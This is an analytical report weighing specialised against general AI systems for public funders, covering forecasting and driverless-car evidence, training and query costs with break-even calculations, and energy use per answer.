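Studies differ on whether AI or physics-based models forecast extreme heat better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of forecasts for 2022. For record-breaking heat three days ahead, a Google model scored 24% better than ECMWF's physics model. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every physics forecast, compared with 9–17% for Google's. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics model's share to a similar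 level, but its overall scores for extremes remained worse.

Another study from 2026 had reached the opposite conclusion. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how both results are possible. Many AI models give a single forecast close to the average of the likely outcomes, so they seldom predict records. Physics models predict extremes more often, so they usually look better when researchers examine only the days when a record was broken. That method ignores false alarms, and measures that count them tend to favour AI. A health ministry comparing heatwave warnings would therefore need to decide beforehand how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed heatwave.

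All these tests compare specialised AI with physics models and human forecasters. They are good evidence that specialised AI can improve a public service, but they don't measure how far a general-purpose model would fall short.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's record has the same limitation, because it compares the company's cars with human drivers. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel in five American urban areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent.

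The human figure comes from police reports. Waymo raised it because about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These corrections are reasonable, but they leave the exact percentage uncertain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police. The second reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's.

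Waymo made driving more trainable by restricting where its cars go. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, from which California barred the company's driverless cars in November. The record is therefore strong evidence about those streets but not about a snowy village road. Waymo's restrictions address a limit that Cuéllar and colleagues described in 2024, that specialised systems are practically useless outside their specialty.

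### Where general models caught up

Finance provided early evidence that a general language model can beat a specialised one. In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About half its training text was financial. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special financial training, on several of the same tasks. GPT-4 was better at most of them, including judging the tone of financial news and answering questions about company accounts, though BloombergGPT was still better at picking out the names of people and organisations. GPT-4 had used far more computing power, so the result showed that scale could outweigh specialised text, not that the financial text was useless.

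General systems overtook specialised ones more gradually in mathematics. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and reached the silver-medal standard. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, while AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Both systems were partly specialised and partly built on language models. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

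A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in ordinary English and wrote proofs within the contest's time limit. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal (Wing, *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*). By 2026 general models had moved on to research mathematics. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and a general model from OpenAI produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem.

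The two Olympiads had different problems, so the scores don't measure exactly how much better the general approach was. Mathematics suited general models because it is easy to check, there is a great deal of written mathematics, and a proof is a kind of text. The large companies also cared about mathematics, partly because they hoped practising it would improve a model's reasoning elsewhere.

Evidence from science and medicine points the same way but is less conclusive. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions that combine scientific knowledge with images of experimental results. Twenty-four general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and four models with extra scientific training averaged 25.0%. The best of the four, which has 397 billion parameters, scored 29.0% and beat several middling general models. The study didn't match models by size, so the general ones may have scored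 higher partly because they were bigger. The paper also notes that leading general models have outperformed specialised ones in clinical medicine.

Hospitals choosing a language model have no firm reason to insist on a medical one. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) reviews models trained further on medical material, such as Google's Med-PaLM 2. These models do well at answering medical questions and summarising notes, but there is no conclusive evidence that they consistently beat general models in everyday clinical work.

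"Specialised" covers two different things, which helps explain these results. BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 specialise in a subject. They take in and produce text, much as a general model does, and a larger general model has usually been trained on text about their subject too. AlphaFold, the weather models and Waymo's software specialise in a kind of data, such as atomic positions, atmospheric measurements or readings from a car's sensors. Training a general model on more text does little to help it match them. A small model that a ministry fine-tunes on its own documents specialises in a subject, so although it may be good value, it competes directly with the next general release.

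General models can catch up with specialised ones quickly. Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise*, a list of one researcher's assumptions about AI, gives the example of an AI tutor that teaches well instead of handing out answers. A year earlier, building one took extensive fine-tuning and a lot of additional software. Several leading models can now do much of the job with simple instructions. A foundation that had funded a three-year project to build such a tutor might have found it obsolete after one year.

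### General models that use specialised ones

Many users don't have to choose between a general system and a specialised one, because a language model can call a protein-folding program. The user gets an accurate structure, but the language model can influence it only through the settings and inputs that the program accepts.

Calpha tries to connect general and specialised models more closely. It attaches two specialised models to Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small general model. The first supplies information about each amino acid. When a user asks for a protein's structure, Qwen produces a marker that starts the second, which works out the coordinates from Qwen's internal state. The eventual aim is for the model to improve its predictions using what it has read or what a scientist tells it.

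So far, sending the information through Qwen has not made predictions more accurate. On the three full test sets, Calpha scored 0.81, 0.64 and 0.90, while a system that connected the two specialised parts directly scored 0.82, 0.68 and 0.92. The teams had trained the two systems somewhat differently. There was no clear difference for chains of 100 to 299 amino acids, but the direct system did better on longer chains in all three sets. Learning about proteins also lowered Qwen's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.

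Much the same group got the opposite result in a related experiment. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned the structures of 1,000 proteins into simple questions, such as whether two amino acids touch, and trained the same Qwen model on them. The model's average score on ten tests of spatial, scientific and general reasoning rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, with gains on all ten. Training on shuffled answers produced no overall gain. The team adjusted only a small set of added parameters, whereas Calpha's training had changed the whole language model and used far more protein data. That may be why one model improved and the other got worse, though the experiments used different tests. Specialised data can evidently improve a general model, but training too heavily on it can also make the model worse.

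A fair argument for building general systems first is that general models now build specialised ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in the FrontierML benchmark, though not yet as well as a human researcher. If agents become better than people at this, a funder could pay for a general model and have it produce specialised tools as needed.

The agent would still need data to train the tool on. AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory measurements that programming could not have replaced. Existing specialised models are valuable for a similar reason. When Liu and colleagues replaced a pretrained folding component with one that started from scratch, the score at the same point in training was 0.27 instead of 0.67. A longer training run would presumably have narrowed the gap, but it would have cost more.

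For now, specialised and general systems mostly complement each other, and which one matters more depends on the task. In protein folding, the specialised program matters more. A general model's structures are close to random without it, whereas a trained biologist can still run the program without the general model, only less conveniently. In mathematics, the general model matters more because it has to find the argument, which a proof checker such as Lean then confirms is valid. If agents get much better at building tools, the case for general systems will become stronger, and data and reliable tests will become the scarce inputs.

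### How a funder could judge a new task

A funder can get a fair idea of which type will win from a few facts about the task.

| Feature of the task | Favours a specialised system | Favours a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Sensor readings, molecular structures, weather grids | Text, computer code, mathematics |
| Past cases with known answers | Many, especially if AI companies don't have them | Few, or already in public text |
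| Variety of requests | The same job thousands of times | Many different or rare jobs |
| Conditions of use | Stable, or the operator can restrict them | Changing in ways nobody can list beforehand |
| Speed of general models' progress on the task | Slow, with a large gap remaining | Fast, with a small gap remaining |

Suppose a farm ministry wants to identify crop diseases from photographs taken on farmers' phones. The job is repetitive, and plant scientists can label thousands of pictures, both of which favour a specialised system. But general models already accept photographs, and a farmer may also want to ask what to do about the disease. The table doesn't show which system would be better in a case like this, so the ministry should run a trial.

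The ministry would set aside photographs from a district and a season that the specialised system had never seen, since a system can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. It would decide in advance how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm. Then it would test the specialised system, the best general model, and that same model using the specialised system as a tool. If the general model came close to the specialised system, the ministry should probably buy it, because the next version may well match the specialised system. If the specialised system led by a margin similar to the one in protein folding, it would be worth building and maintaining.

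The photographs would be a good investment whichever kind of system performs better, because developers can use them to train a specialised model and test a general one. But companies may never collect them. The Center for Global Development expects technology firms to neglect the world's estimated 500 million smallholder farmers, because data about their work are hard to gather and the farmers would bring in little money.

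## What specialised and general systems cost

A ministry that wants software to recognise crop diseases must pay for labelled photographs, training, tests, perhaps a regulator's approval, computing for every answer, and staff to keep the system working. Specialised and general systems differ most in the cost of training, which can be thousands of times higher for a frontier general model than for a good scientific one. But the ministry can rent a general model that a company has already trained, and then it mainly needs to know the price of each answer.

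### Training

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of TPU v3, a Google chip designed for AI, for about a week and fine-tuned it for about four days, using roughly 34,000 core-hours in total. At an assumed $1 per core-hour, one version would cost about $34,000, and DeepMind trained five. OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2, took about 50,000 GPU-hours to train, or $100,000 at $2 an hour. It reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so a team could test a new design for around $3,000.

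Weather models cost about as much to train. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, took about four weeks on 32 newer TPU chips, which comes to about $65,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips to train Grok 4, a general-purpose model from 2025. At about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million, nearly 5,000 times the figure for OpenFold. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI and could be very inaccurate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives a cost of $130 million and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion, though the true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme.

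Some newer models probably cost less to train than Grok 4. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations each. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If it averaged 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, less than a third of the estimate for Grok 4.

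Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said some of the models used considerably less and outsiders had generally overestimated the company's needs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret from competitors. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that McCandlish's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. The figure covers "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may still have needed more.

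### Experiments, data, testing and staff

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training, and $1.8 billion on running finished models for users (inference). A $500 million training run would be a tenth of that $5 billion. Much of the rest goes to trial runs and ideas that fail.

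Staff are expensive too. Epoch AI's *how much does it cost to train frontier ai models* estimates that hardware made up 47–67% of development costs for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, research staff 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. Computing has since become a very large expense even for companies with highly paid researchers. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion on computing in 2025, according to Awesome Capital's *compute costs more than talent in ai* (2026), which repeats Epoch AI's figures.

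A specialised system's training bill can also understate its full cost, because someone else may already have paid for the data. The roughly 100,000 protein structures available before AlphaFold 2 would have cost $1 billion to measure, assuming $10,000 each, but DeepMind could download them for free. A farm ministry might have to collect its own data, and 50,000 labelled photographs at $5 each would cost $250,000, several times the cost of training GraphCast.

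The cost of testing and approval depends more on what a system is used for than on whether it is specialised or general. A hospital would want much the same clinical trial of a cancer-screening tool whichever kind of model read the scans, so a $1 million trial would add $1 million to the cost of either option. The options differ more in how often the hospital has to repeat the tests, since the supplier of a general model may replace it every few months.

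With either kind of system, someone has to get people to use it. The Center for Global Development gives the example of an AI agent that helps patients manage their medication. A health system still has to make sure patients install it, have an internet connection and keep using it. For a poor rural district, this could easily cost more than the software.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this happens in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then had to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, since newer models usually have both.

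For this they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same data and methods but different amounts of computing, so the family showed how much ability extra computing buys. Ho and colleagues attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods and data. Their model is

C = k log(T) + b,

where C is ability, T is training computation, k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the methods. They found that b rose by about 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168. The computation needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

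At that rate, a model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $83 million a year later and $14 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. But the estimates differ widely across the three Llama families, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. After one year, the $500 million model could cost from $10 million to $500 million. The sixfold figure is a reasonable planning assumption only if a large error is tolerable.

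Specialised systems also benefit from more efficient algorithms. Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Chips improving at their usual rate would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

However, small systems may gain less from recent advances than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods improve efficiency only slightly in small training runs but greatly in large ones. In a made-up example, a design that activates only part of a model at a time improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger.

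Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains were about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. The tests were fairly easy and covered only the first stage of training, so the result isn't directly comparable with Ho and colleagues' estimate. But it gives a ministry with a modest budget a good reason to spend on cleaning up its data before paying for new model designs.

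Better methods can also beat a bigger training run. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' method. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI used much less computing to train an early version of o3 than it used for GPT-4.5, mainly by adding reinforcement learning to an existing model.

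Frontier models are still expensive because developers use most of these savings to build more capable ones. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost of a training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. A funder can get last year's capabilities for much less than they cost then, but only by accepting a model that is no longer the best.

### The break-even number of tasks

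A general model becomes cheaper than a collection of specialised ones once it replaces enough of them. The number it must replace depends on six quantities. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Cost of creating the general model | $500 million |
| s | Cost of building one specialised system | $2 million |
| a | Cost of adapting the general model to one task | $0.2 million |
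| g | Cost per query of the general model | $0.002 |
| c | Cost per query of a specialised system | $0.0001 |
| q | Queries per task over the system's life | Varies |

For n tasks, specialised systems cost n(s + qc) in total. The general model costs F + n(a + qg). Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = F / [(s − a) − q(g − c)].

The bracket is the general model's net saving on each additional task. Adapting a model instead of building one saves s − a, or $1.8 million, but the higher cost per answer adds q(g − c). If the added cost equals or exceeds the saving, the bracket is zero or negative and specialised systems are cheaper however many tasks there are.

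| Queries per task | Saving per task from the general model | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1.781 million | 281 |
| 100 million | $1.61 million | 311 |
| 500 million | $0.85 million | 589 |
| 900 million | $0.09 million | 5,556 |
| 1 billion | −$0.1 million | Specialised systems always cheaper |

The number of tasks rises slowly, then very steeply as q approaches 947 million, where the saving disappears. A company with customers in thousands of trades could easily find 311 tasks. A single ministry probably couldn't, so it would be foolish to train a frontier model only for its own use.

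The break-even number also depends heavily on F. If the general model cost $5 billion once experiments and salaries were included, it would need 3,106 tasks at 100 million queries each to break even. If better methods cut F to $83 million, it would need only 52. If each specialised system cost $200,000 a year more to maintain than an adapted general model, s would rise by $1 million over five years, and the break-even number would fall from 311 to 192.

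The formula assumes that both kinds of system do every task equally well, which is false for protein folding, and that every task gets the same number of queries. In practice, a developer that has paid for a general model can use it for any task with fewer than about 947 million queries and build specialised systems for the few tasks with more, such as spam filtering.

The assumed query costs are for short answers. A general model that reasons at length or works as an agent for an hour can cost hundreds of times more, which would make specialised systems cheaper overall at much lower volumes. Some specialised queries are also expensive. On an older GPU, AlphaFold 2 took about a minute to predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids, but about two hours for one with 2,500. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, those predictions would cost roughly 2 cents and $2.10.

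### Renting a model that somebody else paid for

For a ministry that rents a general model, F disappears from the calculation. The company that trained the model tries to recover F, and make a profit, through the price it charges all its customers. If that price is p per query, the ministry should build its own specialised system only when the number of queries exceeds

q = (s − a) / (p − c).

The break-even volume is again about 947 million queries at $0.002 per query, falling to 182 million at $0.01 and 36 million at $0.05. The ministry no longer needs hundreds of tasks to justify a general model, because a single task is enough if the query volume is low.

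Suppose the crop-disease service answers 10 million queries a year for five years. Renting would cost $0.2 million for adaptation and $0.1 million for queries, compared with just over $2 million for a specialised system. The two would cost the same only if the rental price rose about 18-fold, to 3.6 cents a query. For a ministry with ordinary volumes, small differences in price therefore matter less than what happens if the supplier changes the terms.

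Current prices may not cover the supplier's full costs. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024, well below Epoch AI's estimate of its computing bill, so investors were paying for part of what its customers used. Anthropic's position in 2026 looks healthier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of the year, nearly twice the company's compute and infrastructure expense. But Anthropic's computing bill is growing quickly, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

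A supplier can also withdraw a version that the ministry has already tested. If this happened every year and each retest cost $100,000, the ministry would spend $0.5 million on retesting over five years, five times its bill for queries. Renting would still be cheaper than building in this example, at $0.8 million against $2 million, unless the service needed a clinical trial for every new version.

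Competition gives some protection. With these numbers, moving to another company's model would cost another $0.2 million for adaptation, plus testing, so a supplier that raised its price too far would lose the contract. The ministry can make that threat credible by keeping its photographs, test and model instructions in a form that works with any supplier. A contract that guarantees access to one version of the model for several years would also help, and may be worth a higher price per query.

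### Falling prices and small models

Prices per query have fallen extremely fast. CFG cites an OpenAI employee's claim that the price of AI models fell 99% in 18 months, a decline that took solar power almost 40 years. The claim dates from early 2025 and comes from someone with an interest in the answer. Customers' bills haven't fallen as much, because people use far more AI when it gets cheaper. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that total spending on computing was still climbing and that supply couldn't meet demand.

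Cheaper queries favour general models, even if specialised systems get cheaper to run at the same rate. If g and c both fell by 90%, a specialised system would save 90% less on each query, so it would need about 9.5 billion queries, rather than 947 million, to recover the cost of building it.

But that cost may fall too, now that AI agents can train small models for narrow tasks. If s fell from $2 million to $0.3 million and nothing else changed, a specialised system would be cheaper above about 53 million queries. A forecast that "AI will get cheaper" is therefore of little use to a funder who doesn't know whether building or running systems will get cheaper faster.

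Small general models are an option between renting a general system and owning a specialised one. A ministry can fine-tune an openly released small model on crop photographs and run it on its own machines. It pays nothing towards F, as a renter would, but it also gets the cheap answers and protection from withdrawal that come with owning a specialised system.

Suppose fine-tuning a small model cost $0.3 million and each answer cost $0.0002. Over the service's 50 million queries, the small model would cost $0.31 million, almost the same as renting a large one. It would become cheaper above about 56 million queries, far fewer than the 947 million needed to justify building a model from scratch.

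Staff costs could easily reverse this. If the ministry had to hire an engineer at $150,000 a year to look after the small model, that would add $0.75 million over five years, and the ministry would need about 470 million queries to break even with renting. Several ministries could share the engineer, or a university could run the model for all of them. The small model would also have to pass the ministry's trial.

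### Memory chips and other wider costs

A buyer's bill leaves out some costs that fall on other people. AI chips need a lot of high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model's parameters close to the processor for fast reading. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that this memory made up 63% of AI chips' component costs by May 2026, up from 52% at the start of 2024. At that share, a 20% rise in the memory's price would raise component costs by nearly 13%.

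The companies that make this memory also make memory for phones and computers. As they move production towards AI data centres, the resulting shortage has made phones and computers more expensive, so people who never use AI pay part of the cost of expanding it. One ministry's choice of software won't noticeably change the price of memory, but running most of the world's routine tasks on frontier models would require far more memory than running them on small models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

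The price of phones is a particular obstacle to using small models in poor countries. A model that runs on a farmer's phone saves money on data centres and works without a connection, but only if the farmer can afford a phone with enough memory.

Making chips also requires mined minerals. In United Nations University's *Rethinking Tech and Why GPUs Are Not the Future of AI Training*, Marwala points to child labour, exploitative working conditions and environmental damage in the regions that supply them. African countries often export these minerals raw and earn little from them. Marwala hopes a move from GPUs to chips designed specifically for AI will let Africa manufacture hardware instead. More efficient chips would reduce the minerals needed for each answer, but total demand could still rise if people asked for many more answers. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast already ran on Google's specialised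 chips, and this did not change who mines the minerals or who profits from them.

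## How much energy each approach uses

Energy is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model, so it matters to a funder mainly because of emissions and strain on local grids. A specialised system usually uses far less energy per answer than a general one doing the same job. Both amounts are small for most individual buyers, though, and nobody outside the large companies knows how the world's AI energy use divides between the two.

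### What an energy figure includes

An AI system's energy use over its life is

E = T + Ne,

where T is the energy for training, N is the number of queries and e is the energy per query. Queries usually dominate once a model is popular. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024) cites a split at Meta of 10% of AI power capacity for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for running finished models.

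Google has published the most detailed figure for energy use per prompt. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, enough to run a 100-watt television for about nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the rest of the server 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads 0.02 Wh. Counting only the chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh. Neither the 0.24 Wh nor the 0.10 Wh figure includes training.

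A median is also a poor measure of heavy use. Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt, finds the model that answers the middle prompt, and reports that model's average. A few very long requests barely affect the result, but they can make up most of an electricity bill. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests took about 60% of the energy. Multiplying a typical per-prompt figure by the number of prompts people type would miss about 70% of the total today, partly because one prompt can set off several hidden calls to the model.

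Published figures differ mostly because researchers count different things. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 estimates, lists values from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh for a short chat answer. The lowest is for a small open model, and the highest is from a 2023 calculation based on early assumptions. Five estimates that all describe a large commercial service fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, which is close agreement for this field.

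Laboratory tests can also differ from commercial use in how many requests they process at once. A busy data centre processes requests in batches, and *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) shows that energy per token (a word or piece of a word) falls as the batches get bigger. The AI Energy Score project, which gives models star ratings for efficiency, runs one request at a time on an NVIDIA H100 and measures mainly the chip's energy use. Its results are useful for comparing two open models, but they are a poor guide to how much energy a commercial service uses. Some researchers estimate energy use by multiplying running time by a chip's maximum rated power, which *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found nearly always gives a higher figure than measurement does.

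### The first systematic comparison

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of the energy that task-specific and multi-purpose models use to answer. The researchers tested 80 models, each trained for one of ten tasks, such as classifying text or captioning images, and eight multi-purpose models on three of those tasks. Each model handled 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, one at a time, and the researchers repeated every run ten times on the same type of chip.

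Energy use varied greatly by task. Classifying 1,000 texts took 0.002 kilowatt-hours (kWh) on average, while generating 1,000 images took 2.9 kWh, about 1,450 times as much.

Multi-purpose models used more energy than specialised ones for the same task. When judging whether reviews were positive or negative, a specialised model based on BERT, a small language model from Google, emitted 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 texts. The multi-purpose BLOOMz-7B emitted 4.67 grams, nearly 15 times as much. Both ran on the same electricity grid, so their energy use differed by about the same ratio. A specialised classifier only chooses between a few categories, whereas a multi-purpose model produces its answer by choosing from its whole vocabulary. The ratio was smaller for summaries, where specialised models emitted 4–10 grams and multi-purpose models 20–30, because both kinds of model have to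 generate text.

That 15-fold gap overstates the specialised model's advantage, because the two models were not equally accurate. The BERT model was right on 73–85% of the reviews, depending on the dataset, and BLOOMz-7B on 94–98%. Another specialised classifier reached 92% on all three datasets, so a buyer could get most of BLOOMz-7B's accuracy without a general model.

The multi-purpose models were also tiny by today's standards. The largest had 11 billion parameters, and none could write a useful computer program. Luccioni and colleagues saw no convincing evidence that well-defined jobs such as web search needed general models, though they did not object to the models themselves. Whether a job needs a general model is still the right question for a buyer to ask.

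### Newer measurements

UNESCO made a similar case to governments in its 2025 report *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger*, which found that small models tailored to tasks such as translation or summarising could cut energy use by up to 90% without losing performance. That maximum is a tenfold reduction, in line with the 2023 results, but many users would save less.

Zschache and Hartwig (2025), two researchers at the German Environment Agency, ran a test much closer to a ministry's real work. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, they tested how well AI models sorted public comments on where Germany should store its nuclear waste into 14 categories. The best system was a simple statistical classifier that used a small language model to turn each comment into numbers. After training on 189 labelled comments, it sorted another 189 with 57% accuracy, using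 0.12 Wh. Qwen 2.5 72B, a large general model given no labelled examples, reached 51% and used 48.66 Wh, about 400 times as much. A version of Meta's Llama that reasons before it answers reached 46% and used 702 Wh.

Large models did better on four more familiar datasets. On restaurant and shop reviews with one to five stars, Qwen was right 68% of the time and the small classifier 43%. Some of those reviews may have been in the large models' training data, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 25-point gap. In most offices, no energy saving would make up for such a loss of accuracy.

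### Sorting a billion short texts

In Zschache and Hartwig's test, a small classifier used 0.0021 Wh to classify 200 items and was 83% accurate. Llama 3.1 70B used 34.15 Wh and was 88% accurate. At those rates, a government sorting a billion short news items by topic would use about 10.5 kWh with the small classifier and 171 MWh with Llama.

Training adds to the energy each approach uses. Training Llama 3.1 70B took about seven million hours on H100 chips, according to Meta, or 4,900 megawatt-hours (MWh) at the chips' full 700 watts. Nobody has published the training energy of the small language model inside the classifier. BLOOMz-560M, which has twice as many parameters, took 11 MWh according to Luccioni and colleagues, so that figure can serve as a high estimate for the smaller model.

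| | Small classifier | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 88% |
| Energy to sort a billion items | 0.01 MWh | 171 MWh |
| Training energy | About 11 MWh | About 4,900 MWh |
| Total if this job bears all the training | About 11 MWh | About 5,070 MWh |

The last row overstates the government's share of Llama's energy use, since many other people use Llama too. But even if the government counted all of the energy used to train the classifier and none of the energy used to train Llama, Llama would use about 15 times as much energy as the classifier.

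The measured ratio of 16,000 between Llama and the small classifier for sorting alone is less reliable, because the measuring software recorded power only every 15 seconds and the classifier finishes in a second or two. Llama would also be more efficient in a busy data centre. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates up to 2.3 millijoules per token of input for small models of this kind and 449 for a model with 120 billion parameters. If energy rises in proportion to size, and each item with its instructions is 250 tokens long, Llama would need about 18 MWh for the billion items. The classifier needs no instructions, so at 100 tokens an item it would use at most 0.06 MWh. That gives a ratio of about 300, close to the 400 in the nuclear-waste test, so it is safe to say that Llama uses hundreds of times as much energy as the classifier for this kind of work.

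The energy gap alone may not settle which approach to use. At 17 cents per kWh, 171 MWh costs about $29,000. Llama would sort 50 million more items correctly than the classifier, and if a clerk needed a minute to fix each mistake, that would save more than 800,000 hours of work. The government could also run the classifier on every item and send Llama only the 10% with the lowest confidence scores. That would use about 17 MWh and might recover much of the lost accuracy.

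Frontier models take far more energy to train than specialised systems. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours, or about 48,000 MWh at full power. OpenFold took 50,000 chip-hours, or about 20 MWh, assuming 400 watts a chip. But if the frontier model answered a billion messages a day for a year, its training would add only 0.13 Wh to each answer. A specialised system that few people use can therefore take more training energy per answer than a very popular general one.

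### What data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used totals for data centre electricity use. Its *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kWh) in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the total rose 17% that year, while demand for all electricity rose 3%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects about 950 TWh for 2030, or around 3% of world demand.

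The agency's newest outlook, from November 2026, is similar. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports the possible doubling, and *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) attributes the rise in emissions mainly to AI. If electricity use doubles while emissions rise 70%, each kWh will cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than now.

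AI accounts for a minority of this electricity. Bahi cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that servers designed for AI will use 31% of a 565 TWh total in 2026. That is 175 TWh, or about 0.6% of the world's electricity. In 2024, Cuéllar and colleagues put AI's share of the world's electricity at under 0.25%. The two estimates may not cover the same machines, but AI's share has clearly grown.

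No published data divide those 175 TWh between general and specialised AI. Gartner counts by type of server and the IEA by type of data centre, but the same servers and data centres can run both kinds of AI. Short chat answers probably account for very little of the total. A billion of them a day, OpenAI's reported volume in late 2024, would use about 0.12 TWh a year. The rest goes to training, experiments, video, agents, recommendation systems and many other uses, and only the companies know the proportions. Garland and Heneghan want suppliers to disclose energy use by type of task, and a large buyer could require that in its contracts.

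An individual buyer accounts for a small share of AI's energy use. In Garland and Heneghan's model, a university with 20,000 students now uses about 17 MWh a year for AI, or less than 1 kWh per student. Heavy use of agents could raise this to 287 MWh by 2030, although their range for that year is 42 to 831 MWh.

### Cheaper answers and longer tasks

Supporters of general AI can reply that efficiency gains are already solving the problem. Google cut the energy use of its median prompt 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Most of the gain came from better models, including small ones distilled from larger ones, the method Marwala recommends for Africa. A similar improvement would reduce Llama's 171 MWh to about 5 MWh. Llama would still use many times more energy than the small classifier, but few governments would care about the difference.

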